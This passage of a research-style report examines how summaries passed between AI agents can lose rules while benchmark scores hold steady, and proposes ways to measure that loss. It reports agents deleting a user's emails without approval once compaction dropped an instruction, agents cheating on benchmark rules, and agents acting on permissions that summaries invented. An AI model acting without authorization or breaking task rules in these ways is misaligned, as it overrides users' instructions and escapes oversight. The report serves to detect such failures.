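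In symbols, let v be the upstream model, w a downstream model, and v′ and w′ their new versions. Each model has a fixed test with a loss, ℓ, which is lower for better performance. A self-defeating improvement occurs when:

ℓᵥ(v′) ≤ ℓᵥ(v), but ℓ_w(w′) > ℓ_w(w)

The downstream test uses fixed examples, but they pass through the upstream model before reaching the downstream one, so a worse input affects the downstream score. A per-agent benchmark of clean, pre-written summaries bypasses the upstream model, so upstream errors cannot affect the score.

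Wu and colleagues divide the downstream model's excess loss into three parts. The excess is measured against w*, the best downstream model possible. Let w† be the best model that could work from v's output, and w†_H the best one within H, the set of models available to the developers. Writing w∘v for a downstream model that works from v's output, the parts are:

- **Upstream error:** ℓ_w(w†∘v) − ℓ_w(w*), the loss caused by the upstream model's output.
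- **Approximation error:** ℓ_w(w†_H∘v) − ℓ_w(w†∘v), the loss caused by the limits of the available models.
- **Estimation error:** ℓ_w(w∘v) − ℓ_w(w†_H∘v), the loss caused by failing to find the best available model.

Each part is an average over the data, and the parts sum to the total excess. For example, suppose the best possible system would get 1% of letters wrong. The best possible drafter working from the summaries would get 9% wrong, the best available drafting agent 11%, and the agent in use 14%. The upstream error is then 8 percentage points, the approximation error 2 and the estimation error 3. Improving the drafting agent could remove at most the 5 points of approximation and estimation error.

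Upstream error can rise even as the upstream score improves. Wu and colleagues identify two causes. In a loss mismatch, the upstream and downstream tests penalise different mistakes. For example, a summary may lose the same marks for a wrong notice period as for a wrong postcode, even if one matters more downstream. In a distribution mismatch, the upstream test concentrates on cases that matter little downstream. In their example, an image model gets better at separating cats from dogs by representing all dogs alike, which makes it less useful to a model that identifies breeds.

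They also found self-defeating improvements in the kind of system used in self-driving cars. One model estimates distance from a pair of images, and two others use its output to detect cars and pedestrians. The distance model's test measures error in disparity, which is how far an object shifts between the two images. Nearby objects shift more. The table gives results for one of the two detector designs they tried.

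| Test | Old distance model | New distance model |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity error (lower is better) | 1.28 | 1.21 |
| Car detection (higher is better) | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Pedestrian detection (higher is better) | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrian detection, trained only on nearby pedestrians | 30.53 | 34.20 |

The new distance model was more accurate at close range but less accurate at long range, where most of the cars were. Wu and colleagues therefore attribute the small fall in car detection to upstream error, caused by a loss mismatch. Pedestrian detection also fell, even though the test covered only people within 20 metres, where the new model was more accurate. The detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose positions had become noisier. When the researchers removed these from its training data, the new distance model improved detection, so the fault in this case lay in the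 downstream model's ability to use better input.

### From retrained models to prompted agents

Most drafting agents follow a prompt, and nobody retrains them when the summaries change. The definition of a self-defeating improvement still applies if we replace "retrained" with "given a revised prompt", or if the drafting agent stays unchanged.

Upstream error applies here almost unchanged, because it depends on what the summary contains and what the task requires. Loss mismatch corresponds to a scoring rule that weights all claims equally, and distribution mismatch corresponds to an unrepresentative test set. For approximation error, H is the set of drafting agents a company could obtain by choosing among models, prompts and settings.

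Wu and colleagues attribute estimation error to training on too few examples with an imperfect method. A company that only writes prompts does no such training, but it may still miss the best available prompt because it has tried only a few prompts on a few cases. The 2021 theory includes no formula for how quickly that error shrinks.

Commey's experiments show why a prompt revision needs its own tests, since a seemingly harmless addition can cause a large loss on one task. He tried several prompts on two small models, with 30 cases for each type of task. Stronger instructions about the required output improved strict data extraction for both models. But when he added generic rules to the user's prompt, Qwen 2.5 met the requirements of a task based on retrieved documents in 9 cases, down from 26. He tested each model on its own, so the experiments don't measure damage along a chain.

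### Later work on compound systems

Research on compound systems, which combine several language-model calls or other components, gives more reason for optimism. Chen, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems*, found that improving one component while the others stay the same often improves the system's final performance. In one test, the first component had to find a question in a table of 200 entries and the second had to answer it. Neither of the two models tested did well in both roles, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet was perfect at finding the question and Gemini 1.5 Pro at answering it, so together they answered every question correctly.

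This finding is compatible with unchanged benchmark scores because Chen and colleagues measure component performance differently. They use a language model, given the correct final answer, to judge each component on its actual inputs and outputs within the system. Their method can also add the system's final performance to the component's score. In the two-version example, such a measure could favour version A because it would account for which errors reached the draft.

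Their theory also assumes that the best model for one role stays the best whichever models fill the other roles, and that improving one component never harms another. They acknowledge that real systems don't always meet these conditions. A new summarising agent whose style confuses the drafting agent would violate the second condition.

In *Optimas*, Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025) require each component's score to be aligned with the system's final result. A score is aligned if, whenever it ranks one output above another, the higher-ranked output leads to an equal or better final result on average. To train such a score, they run the system up to one component, sample two outputs from it, and run the rest of the system several times from each. They then label the output with the better average final result as the preferred one.

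They compared these trained scores with the judgements of GPT-4o, which was given 20 examples. Across five systems, GPT-4o picked the output that led to the better final result 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. The trained scores were right 78.0% of the time, so the outputs contained usable evidence about which would work better. None of the five systems summarised a record and then drafted a document from it, and newer judges may do better. Still, the result is a reason not to trust a general impression of which summary is better.

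An aligned score can also become outdated. When Wu, Sarthi and colleagues change one component, they update the scores of the others, because the same output may now lead to a different result. They keep a change only if it improves the whole system's performance on a small validation set. A company that replaces its drafting agent has the same reason to reconsider how it scores its summaries.

### Multiplying reliabilities

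A common rule estimates a chain's reliability by multiplying the reliabilities of its steps. For five agents that are each right 95% of the time, it gives 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. The rule is useful for showing that small error rates accumulate, but it assumes that errors are independent, that later agents never repair them, and that any error ruins the result.

If five agents each fail on 5% of files, the chain succeeds on 95% when they all fail on the same files and on 75% when their failures never overlap. Each agent's own score is 95% in both cases. Agents built on the same model may well find the same files difficult, which would make the rule too pessimistic. Wu, Guo and colleagues construct a case in which replacing a flawed model with a perfect one makes the final result worse. Two models make opposite errors, and a third uses the pattern to get every answer right. Replacing one of the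 first two removes information that the third needs.

The share of sound documents is also higher when later agents repair errors. Suppose each later agent has a 20% chance of correcting a faulty document it receives and a 5% chance of spoiling a sound one. After five agents, about 85% of the documents are sound, compared with 77% without repair.

The two-version example breaks the third assumption. Only 60 of the 100 summaries are free of errors, so the rule would predict no more than 60 good drafts. If the drafting agent adds no errors of its own, version A leads to 96 good drafts and version B to 80. The 98% score for individual claims would instead predict 98 good drafts, too many for either version.

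Even if all three assumptions were true, they would not cover errors that arise when correct parts are combined. Shin and colleagues give an example from addition. To add 1160 and 2245, a program splits each number in two and correctly computes 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105. Joining the answers gives 33105, but the correct sum is 3405.

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured such losses between language-model calls in *The Decomposition Tax*. They gave maths problems to a sequence of four calls to the same model. In one arrangement, each later call received only the previous call's output. In the other, it also received the original problem. The model, the instructions for each stage and the limit on output length were the same in both arrangements.

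| Model, on 200 problems from MATH-500 | Single call | Four calls, previous output only | Four calls, with the original problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12B | 79.5% | 15.0% | 55.5% |
| gemma-4-12B | 86.5% | 45.0% | 82.0% |

If each stage had a fixed reliability, the two four-call arrangements would give the same result. Much of the difference between them comes from the first stage's instructions, which covered the quantities and the question but omitted the relationships between the quantities, which later stages needed. In a related three-stage test, telling gemma-3-12B to include those relationships reduced the gap between the arrangements from 36.5 points to 7.0.

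These were among the largest losses in the study, which covered 21 open models of up to 24 billion parameters. With the same four-stage sequence, the gap was clearly above zero for 17 of 20 models on MATH-500. Maths problems are unusually sensitive to a missing relationship, so the losses may not be the same size for letters.

Multiplying the agents' scores gives the exact chance that every agent is right if each score is the chance that an agent is right when all the earlier agents were right, measured in the chain itself. A drafting agent's score on sound summaries is close to that chance if those summaries resemble the live ones. The summarising agent's 98% is not, because it is measured per claim and doesn't account for which claims the draft needs.

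### When an end-to-end test would show the fall

Testing the finished letters can reveal the fall in quality if the test covers enough of them. In the two-version example, checking 100 letters from each version would show a difference of 16 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 9. If the number of defective letters rose only from 4 to 8, the margin of error would be larger than the 4-point difference. Detecting changes in live use also requires enough cases.

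The test must run the deployed agents on material similar to what they handle in use. The graders need the contract files as well as the summaries, plus a list of what each letter requires.

A final result can be correct despite a serious omission in an earlier step. *Peering Inside the Black Box* (2025) examined language models that translate planning problems into mathematical form, including the constraints a solution must satisfy. In one case, the model identified only 50% of the constraints correctly, yet the resulting solution was optimal. This can happen when the best solution satisfies the missing constraints anyway. Similarly, a letter that ignores board approval will look fine in every test case where the board has already approved, and the omission will cause harm only in a case where the board hasn't.

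An end-to-end score also gives little help in finding the cause of a failure. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (2026) sorted 240 groups of runs from a multi-stage system by outcome. It found 143 in which a failure to produce or validate the required format spread through the system, 71 in which the system detected a problem but didn't recover, and 17 clear successes. These failures need different repairs, but a single failure rate of 93% combines them. The rate was 72% even with undamaged evidence, which means many failures had causes other than the damage the experiment introduced.

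*Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compares testing parts of a system separately or together to unit and integration testing in software engineering. It argues for using both, since an end-to-end score shows that something failed but not what to fix. It is an opinion paper by researchers at Tessl, a company that publishes its own methods for evaluating coding agents. But the leaderboard results it cites support testing the whole system. On the same set of computer-terminal tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 58.0% and 79.8%, depending on the software that supplied its prompts and tools.

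## Experiments in which scores held while the work got worse

The clearest measured case comes from coding agents that compact their own history into summaries. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) measured how well these agents completed long tasks and, separately, whether their summaries still contained the task's rules. For two of the models, task scores barely changed with how often the agents compacted their history, even though rules were missing from the first summary onwards.

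### Task scores at different compaction thresholds

Salle and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which have context windows of about a million tokens, and GPT-5.3-Codex, which has a window of 400,000. All four ran in OpenCode, open-source software that gives a model its tools and prompts. When a run reached a set number of tokens, the model replaced its whole history with a summary it wrote, a step called compaction. The researchers varied this threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Between the lowest and highest settings, compactions per run fell from about 15 to about two for GPT-5.4, and from about 28 to about one for GPT-5.3-Codex. Gemini averaged only one compaction per run even at the lowest threshold, so its results are not very informative.

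The tasks came from three benchmarks:

- **PaperBench:** The agent writes code to reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper, and a language model grades the code. The researchers used three of the 20 papers.
- **ProgramBench:** The agent rebuilds a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The score is the share of tests passed. The main analysis used two file managers.
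- **PostTrainBench:** The agent has ten hours to improve a small language model through further training. The researchers used two such models and three target tests.

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every threshold on PaperBench and ProgramBench. GPT-5.3-Codex's scores also changed little on ProgramBench, but on PaperBench it scored 0.38 at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 and above. Results on PostTrainBench varied too much to support a conclusion.

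With two runs per task and setting, each score is based on about six PaperBench runs or four ProgramBench runs, which is enough to detect a collapse but not a modest decline. The scores cover only runs that ended in a valid submission. PaperBench had no failed runs, but on the other two benchmarks an increase in failures would not have lowered the score.

### Rules that disappeared from the summaries

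ProgramBench's instructions contain three rules against cheating: do not copy the original program, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. The rules appear only in the first message, so after compaction they remain in the agent's context only if its summary repeats them. Claude Sonnet 5 checked each summary separately and counted a rule as dropped unless the summary explicitly stated it. One of the researchers labelled 110 summaries without seeing the model's labels. Agreement was high, and in 16 of the 21 disagreements the model counted a rule as kept when the researcher did not, so the figures probably understate how often summaries dropped rules.

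| Model | Summaries missing all three rules | Summaries missing at least one | Average rules missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 43% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 90% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 99% | 2.73 |

The models were explicitly prompted to include constraints that should persist in their summaries. Across the three models, the first summary was missing an average of 0.92 rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary drew on the previous one, and nothing restored a dropped rule. Part of the rise may come from a changing mix of models, because the OpenAI models dropped more rules than Claude and also compacted more often, so they produced a larger share of the later summaries.

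Salle and colleagues then examined 44 real coding sessions from a dataset called SWE-chat, in which people gave instructions as the work went on. A model extracted 269 instructions that still applied when compaction occurred, and the next summary kept 81% of them. Summaries lost 6.2% of feature requests, which describe what to build, but 35.9% of working instructions, such as pausing for review between phases. They also lost 36.8% of exclusions, such as files the agent must not touch. A second judge, from a different company, put the overall loss at 24.5% instead of 19%, but also found that feature requests survived best.

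Salle and colleagues attribute the steady task scores to where information is stored. After compaction, a coding agent can reread its files to see what it has built, so it can keep scoring well with a poor summary, but it can't recover an instruction that existed only in the conversation. This doesn't explain why the summary favours feature requests, which the agent could often recover from its files anyway. The researchers suggest that a model writes down what it needs to continue the task, and that it needs the rules only to continue correctly. They did not test this second explanation.

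### From a missing rule to a broken one

A missing rule does no harm if the agent never has a chance to break it, so Salle and colleagues rescored the ProgramBench and PostTrainBench runs, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. The ordinary score stayed within 0.07 of the task average however many compactions a run contained. The new score fell from 0.03 below average in runs with no compaction to 0.28 below in runs with 32 or more. This pattern is consistent with ordinary scores not reflecting the damage, but runs with more compactions were also longer, which gave the agent more time to break a rule. There were also few violations, at most three per model in each group.

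A closer test followed each ProgramBench rule from one compaction to the next, excluding runs that had broken a rule before the first compaction. Agents broke the rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) where the latest summary had dropped it, and in 3 of 1,040 cases (0.3%) where the summary had kept it. Chance could easily produce that difference. In the SWE-chat sessions, agents violated 7 of 24 dropped instructions that became relevant again, compared with 26 of 137 that the summary had kept. This difference is also inconclusive.

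The main text states that cheating began before the first compaction, so rules lost in compaction could not have started it. The paper's counts support this only for Claude Opus 4.6, which began cheating before the first compaction in 10 of the 12 runs where it broke a rule. For the two OpenAI models, the figure was 1 in 21.

The effect was much larger in a task where the rule governed the agent's next action. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had an agent running gpt-oss-120b review an email inbox and suggest deletions, with the instruction "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. These were 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the instruction and 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it.

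Repeating the instruction straight after compaction, with the same summaries, reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. This is good evidence that the instruction's absence caused many of the deletions. The 100 sessions combine 20 random seeds with five follow-up messages, so they amount to fewer than 100 independent trials. The experiment had no separate task score, but a test that measured only how many unwanted emails were removed would have counted the unauthorised deletions as progress.

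In a larger test, Wang, Zhang and colleagues inserted user constraints into long conversations and research logs, and found that compaction kept only 17% of them on average. Neither this figure nor the 81% for SWE-chat is a general survival rate for rules, and the gap between them probably has several causes. Most of the compaction methods tested used small open models or no language model at all. The inserted constraints often had nothing to do with the surrounding conversation, whereas the SWE-chat instructions concerned work in progress, and more than a third were feature requests. But relevance can't fully explain the gap, because no method kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints taken from real requests to software projects.

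### How far the results apply to a separate drafting agent

In most of these tests, one agent writes a summary for itself. A chain of two agents should lose rules in the same way, because a drafting agent that receives only the summary also depends on it for any rule stored nowhere else. If the company writes "no notice without board approval" into the drafting agent's permanent instructions, the agent will still have that rule even if the summary omits it. A chain with one handoff is more like the first summary in a run, which lacked about one rule in three, than the thirtieth.

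Task scores are less likely to stay steady in the contract example, because the drafting agent has no files to reread. Gaps in the summary should therefore harm the letter more than they harmed the code.

In one of the compaction methods that Salle and colleagues compared, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote the summaries and the main model continued from them. On PaperBench at the lowest threshold, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18, while Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well as with its own summaries. Haiku and Opus come from the same developer, which might explain why they worked well together. The exact losses are uncertain because there were few runs, but a company that has tested a summarising agent with one drafting agent should not assume that its summaries will suit another.

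Saving the full history to a file, where the agent could look it up, did not reliably help. PaperBench scores stayed about the same for the two models that had larger windows and compacted often, but GPT-5.3-Codex's score fell to about 0.24.

### Better formatting with worse evidence

Operators often check whether an agent's output has the required format, for example whether every field is present and software can read it. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* tested how well this check works when the evidence gets worse. The experiment used 60 cases based on complaints to the US consumer finance regulator, each in four versions: clean, condensed with details lost, missing some items, and containing conflicting material. One model, GLM-5.2, processed every version in three stages. It first made a decision, then audited the evidence and the decision, and in the last stage,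 called escalation, was supposed to recover from any problem. Of 720 planned calls, 713 left usable records.

The table gives the share of outputs at each stage that had a valid format, and the share that also counted as successful.

| Evidence | Valid format: decision | Valid format: audit | Valid format: escalation | Success at the three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51% | 52% | 42% | 51%, 52%, 42% |
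| Condensed | 85% | 80% | 72% | 0% |
| Missing items | 58% | 68% | 53% | 0% |
| Conflicting | 79% | 88% | 63% | 0% |

Comparing each damaged case with its clean version gives nine estimates, one for each type of damage at each stage. Format validity rose in all nine, by 7 to 37 percentage points, so an operator who monitored only format would have concluded that the system was improving. The 95% intervals for the three missing-item estimates included zero, however. Stage success fell in all nine comparisons, by 41 to 52 points, with every interval below zero.

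The fall in success is hard to interpret because nobody independently checked the model's decisions. An output counted as successful if it had a valid format and the model had also given a positive answer in a field for judging validity. The model gave that answer for every correctly formatted output from clean evidence and for none from damaged evidence. But marking an output as invalid because the evidence is incomplete may be correct. The experiment shows that the format check and the model's own assessment stopped agreeing when the evidence was damaged, but not that the model's decisions became worse.

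The rise in format validity may also be particular to this system. About half of the outputs had an invalid format even with clean evidence, so the rate had plenty of room to rise. Shorter evidence may have been easier to fit into the required fields, but the experiment did not test this or any other explanation. It also used one model and one run, so it does not show how much the results would vary if repeated.

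The audit stage flagged damaged evidence in all 141 of its correctly formatted outputs for damaged cases, but in six of these another field recorded false assurance. The escalation stage recovered in none of its 112 correctly formatted outputs. These labels also came from the model. The detection rates cover only damaged evidence, so they don't measure how often the audit would have raised a false alarm.

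Even so, the difference between detecting an error and recovering from it matters for a drafting chain. The paper points out that a stage can identify a problem without having the evidence or authority to resolve it. A reviewing agent might notice that the summary gives no basis for the notice period, but it can't supply the right one without the contract. Its warning is useful only if the system stops the letter, retrieves the clause or asks a person.

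### A test that does show losses

Task completion fell substantially in an experiment that used the same agent to continue each task from a summary and changed only the model that wrote the summary. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 79 web research tasks, 96 software repairs and 25 office-style tasks from an internal collection. It included only tasks that the continuing agent had already solved in all three attempts. For each task, the researchers stopped a successful run a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through and had each of 12 models condense the history to about 10% of its length.

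Claude Opus 4.8 continued the research and coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 Codex continued the office tasks. Each agent received the summary, the original instructions word for word, and the files as they stood. It could take no more actions than the original run had needed from that point. Chen, Chen and colleagues ran three continuations from every summary. The agents completed 56.7% of tasks on average, and the rate ranged from 46.0% with summaries by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro to 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5.

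Research and coding results moved in opposite directions as compaction came later. The table compares the average result across the 12 summarising models with a control in which the agent had neither the history nor a summary.

| Point of compaction | Research, with summary | Research, without | Coding, with summary | Coding, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter through | 52.9% | 26.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% |
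| Halfway | 42.6% | 15.4% | 72.7% | 58.1% |
| Three-quarters through | 34.6% | 7.4% | 86.1% | 71.9% |

These results support the idea that files can make up for a poor summary. Without any account of the earlier work, the coding agent still solved 71.9% of the late-stage tasks, because the earlier edits were still in the project's files. When Chen, Chen and colleagues reset the files to their original state, it solved only 15.6%. A research agent doesn't save its work in files this way, so the names it has considered and rejected exist only in its history. A drafting agent has the same problem, and it is worse off than the research agent if it can't search.

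The falling research scores don't necessarily mean that later summaries were worse. Having a summary added 26 to 27 percentage points at every stage, while scores without one fell from 26.9% to 7.4%. An agent stopped three-quarters of the way through also had fewer actions left to redo lost work. Among research tasks stopped at the same point, the researchers found no significant link between the number of actions left and success, but that comparison doesn't rule out an effect between stages.

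The average of 56.7% also overstates how often compaction makes a task impossible. The perfect starting record comes from the original runs, not from new continuations with the full history and the same action limit. In each type of task, more than 90% of failures happened because the agent ran out of actions. Some of those agents might have finished with a higher limit, and some might have run out even with the full history.

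Comparing summarising agents on only one type of task could hide a large difference between them. The continuing agent completed 76.0% of coding tasks with summaries by GPT-5.6 Sol and 75.0% with summaries by Gemini 3.8 Flash. On office tasks, it completed 20.0% with GPT-5.6 Sol's summaries and 56.0% with Gemini 3.8 Flash's. The size of this gap is uncertain because there were only 25 office tasks.

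A model also compared the summaries with lists of information the continuing agent needed, and judged that they omitted 25.3% of the items and distorted 5.6%. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) attributed roughly 90% of compaction failures in another set of coding and research runs to omissions. In one research run, the agent had three candidate names and had partly verified the correct one, Tom. The summary listed only the other two as awaiting verification, so the agent investigated them and never returned to Tom.

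### The missing experiment

The four main studies differ in who wrote the summary and what the next agent could still consult, and these differences affect how closely each study resembles a drafting chain.

| Study | Source of the summary | What the next agent could consult | Score that held or rose | Measure that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salle and colleagues | Usually the same agent | Its own files | Task score, for two models | Rules stated in the summary |
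| Wang, Zhang and colleagues, inbox test | The same model | The mailbox | None reported | Compliance with the user's instruction |
| *Evidence-State Reliability* | Evidence damaged by the experimenter | The damaged evidence and earlier stages' output | Format validity | The model's own judgement of validity |
| Chen, Chen and colleagues | Twelve models in turn | The original instructions, tools and any files | None reported | Tasks completed |

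None of these experiments tests a summarising agent paired with a separate drafting agent. CompAct-Bench comes closest, because one model condenses the record and another continues from the result. But its continuing agent has tools and produces an answer or repair that can be marked right or wrong, whereas a letter can meet most of its requirements and still omit the most important one. The benchmark also doesn't score the summarising models separately, so it can't show their scores holding steady while completion falls. A direct test of silent degradation would change the summarising agent, keep the drafting agent the same, and compare both agents' benchmark scores with the quality of the finished documents.

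## What to measure between the agents

To find out whether a chain is getting worse, an operator has to compare the source record, the summary and the draft from the same live case. Most of the comparisons should start with the summary, because errors become harder to detect once the drafting agent has calculated from them or rewritten them. The operator can run these checks on a sample of finished cases without delaying letters.

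The table applies four measurements to the faults in the contract summary.

| Measurement | 60 days instead of 90 | Board approval missing | "Unaudited estimate" missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim support | Found | Missed | Found only if the checker looks beyond the number |
| Coverage | Found | Found if a question asks who must approve | Found if a question asks how certain the amount is |
| Rule survival | Found only if the list includes the notice period | Found | Found only if the list includes caveats |
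| Paired replay | Found if the two drafts give different periods | Found if only the draft from the contract file mentions approval | Found if only the draft from the contract file qualifies the amount |

### Claim support

To measure claim support, a checker splits the summary into individual claims and finds the relevant passages in the source record. It then labels each claim as supported, contradicted or absent from the record. The operator reports the share of claims in each group, and should give separate figures for the claims that drafts rely on.

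The checker should confirm that the contract file states an amount such as $2.4 million with the same certainty and conditions as the summary, not just the same number. Long records are harder to check because an early clause may support a 60-day notice period that a later amendment raised to 90. The checker therefore has to look for contradicting passages even after it finds a supporting one.

Small entailment models, which estimate whether one text follows from another, need little compute for the check but can read only short passages. Mishra's detector, CHARM, uses one that reads 512 tokens at a time, covers longer outputs in overlapping windows and keeps the lowest score. Run alone, this component added 74 milliseconds per stage. A large language model can read longer passages but may need a separate call for each claim.

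### Coverage

Coverage questions can find omissions in a summary. Someone writes questions from the source record without seeing the summary, and a model answers them from the summary alone, where it may answer "not stated". A marker then compares the answers with the record. The result shows which facts are missing, which an estimate of mutual information does not.

The operator should report figures, conditions, exclusions and caveats separately, because a combined total can hide losses. In this invented example, the total stays the same for two months while the summaries lose more of the rules.

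| Type of question | Number asked | Correct in March | Correct in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures | 40 | 34 | 39 |
| Conditions | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Exclusions | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Caveats | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 60 | 50 | 50 |

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) proposes a similar test for compaction, in which a model answers questions about facts from its earlier history. It argues that accuracy on the final task is an average that hides lost information and doesn't show where the loss occurred. The test would also compare the answers with the compaction method's prediction of what it kept, to check whether the method can identify what it lost.

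According to the paper, questions that a model can answer by matching words also make a summary look better than it is. For example, a model could answer "Does termination need board approval?" by finding the word "board". "Can the finance director end this contract alone?" is a better test of whether the summary preserved the approval rule.

A model may also guess correctly or know the answer from training. Asking the same questions without the summary shows how often this happens. Coverage still does not detect omissions that no question covers, or false additions to the summary. Writing the questions takes a lot of work for a long file, but the company can reuse them to compare two versions of its summarising agent.

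### Rule survival

A rule-survival check starts with a list of every instruction in the source record that limits what the drafting agent may do. After the handoff, a checker labels each one as intact, weakened or missing. Salle and colleagues tried a second judge model and found that the measured loss depends partly on which model does the judging. A company that changes its judge should therefore rescore some old summaries with the new one before comparing results from different months.

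The operator should count damaged rules separately from forbidden actions, as Sun and colleagues do. Counting only the actions would make a damaged summary look harmless whenever the drafting agent happened to be cautious.

An exact word search is enough when the required information is a fixed identifier. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a test of models that build AI agents, includes a coding sub-agent that sees only what a coordinating agent writes to it, apart from any saved files. The code must use certain field names, which either appear in the coordinating agent's messages or do not. When a field was missing from the code, the researchers assigned one of three causes:

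- The coordinating agent had the field name but did not pass it on.
- The coordinating agent never obtained it.
- The sub-agent received it and still made a mistake.

Failure to pass on a name affected at least 29 of 292 builds (9.9%). The count excludes cases where a name arrived after the sub-agent had written the code, because the researchers attributed those failures to the sub-agent. Separating failures by where they occurred would also help with the contract letter. If the letter omits the board approval condition, the condition may be missing from the file, it may have been left out of the summary, or the drafting agent may have overlooked it. But a search for "board" would accept the weakened phrase "Board approval to follow", so a judge needs to check rules written in ordinary prose.

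The check should also run in reverse, because a summary can add rules and permissions. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) compared agents' handoff summaries with a ledger of what the agents were allowed to do. On new test cases, two small open models invented or overstated restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries, and permissions in 0.1% and 1.3%. One summary treated a manager's approval as valid although he had withdrawn it. In the contract example, a summary might add that the signatory has full authority.

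A rule-based program flagged 289 of Chu's summaries for unsupported permissions, but two model-based readers jointly confirmed only 39. Such a program can select summaries for closer reading, but the number it flags is a poor estimate of the error rate.

### Paired replay

The measurements so far show that the summary changed, but not whether the change affected the letter. To test this with a paired replay, the operator runs the drafting agent once from the summary and once from the source record, keeping the model, instructions and settings the same. A checker then compares both drafts with the record. Any consistent difference between the drafts must come from what the agent received.

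Suppose the company replays 50 files. Both letters are sound in 35 cases and both are defective in 4. Only the letter from the summary is defective in 9 cases, and only the letter from the full contract file in 2. The failure rates are 26% with summaries and 12% with full files, a difference of 14 percentage points. Better summaries may not prevent the 4 failures that also occurred with the full file.

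Drafts can also differ by chance. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tasks (a benchmark called AgentProp-Bench in an earlier version of the paper). Two runs of GPT-4o-mini with identical settings received different verdicts on about 15% of tasks, even at temperature 0, which minimises random variation. Each version of the letter therefore needs several runs.

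Chu ran the next agent four times on each input, restoring the task to the same point before each run. In some runs, Chu replaced the unsupported sentences with neutral filler. In others, Chu edited different sentences as a control. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent acted without authorization after being given a false permission, or asked for confirmation after being given a false restriction.

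| Input to the next agent | Acted without permission | Asked for confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Original summary | 24 of 120 | 126 of 148 |
| Unsupported sentences replaced | 7 of 120 | 119 of 148 |
| Other sentences edited | 25 of 120 | 126 of 148 |
| Full history | 0 of 120 | 51 of 148 |

The results suggest that the false permissions caused most of the unauthorised actions, although Chu decided to combine the two sets of runs in that column only after seeing the results. Replacing the sentences about restrictions made no statistically significant difference in the planned test (p = 0.58). Stating the true permission reduced confirmation requests to 43 of 148. Many of these summaries probably lacked a fact that the next agent needed, such as where it was allowed to publish a document, and deleting a false sentence could not supply that fact.

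The full-history runs restore missing content but make the input much longer, and models handle very long inputs less reliably. A letter written from several hundred pages might also omit board approval. The two letters would then match, and the replay would show no damage from the summary. Some records may not fit into the drafting agent's context window.

A third draft, from a corrected summary of about the same length, helps separate these effects. If this draft includes board approval and the draft from the original summary does not, the summary's length cannot explain the difference. Replay takes a lot of compute because the drafting agent has to read the full record, possibly several times, so most operators would use it on a sample.

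### Test files and human corrections

Live cases have no answer key, so a company can prepare contract files whose terms it knows and pass them through the live chain at regular intervals. An unusual notice period, such as 77 days, is better than a common one that the drafting agent might guess. The files should also include a board-approval clause and an unaudited amount, so the test covers all three faults.

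Because the files stay the same, a worse result points to a change in the chain or to chance. The files can't show whether incoming contracts have changed, so the company still needs to sample live cases. It should also check the answer key. Gurram audited the stored solutions for 945 checkable tasks and found that 360 (38%) contradicted what the user had asked for.

Scoring the drafting agent against the true answer can be misleading. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) explains that an agent that has left the reference path may never have seen the information it needs to get back on it. If a test accepts only the reference values, the scoring rule determines the measured recovery rate in advance. The paper proposes also giving credit for a correct step from the value the agent has. For example, if a drafting agent receives "60 days" from a faulty summary and correctly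 calculates 30 April, the date is wrong, but the error came from the summary.

The company can also plant a known error in a test summary and count how often the drafting agent adopts it. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) used individual agents' responses to predict how errors would spread through a larger system. Across ten subject areas, the rank correlation between predicted and measured spread averaged 0.81, where 1 means identical rankings. Predictions of the amount of spread were less reliable, with average errors ranging from 0.02 to 0.49 depending on the area. Such tests may be better at showing which agents spread errors most than at forecasting the number of bad letters.

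Human corrections give evidence that does not depend on an automated judge. Managers often edit letters before sending them, and the company can separate changes of style from corrections of three faults: wrong facts, missing conditions and lost caveats. This evidence arrives only after the chain has written the letter, and it depends on what the manager checks. A manager who has only the summary would probably miss all three faults.

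Gurram's experiment shows that people can agree with one another and still be wrong. Three annotators marked 100 agent runs using task descriptions, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", that did not contain the correct answers. They agreed closely, but their majority verdict differed from the verdict of a program that checked the actual tool results in 18 of 85 comparable runs. A review of the correct results supported the program in 16 of those 18 runs and the annotators in none, and the other two were ambiguous.

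A fall in corrections could mean better letters or less careful review. Having someone check a random sample of letters, including ones managers left unchanged, against the contract files would help distinguish the two.

### What to log

For each case, the company should keep the following under one identifier:

- The source record exactly as the summarising agent received it, including tool results and any cuts made to fit the context window.
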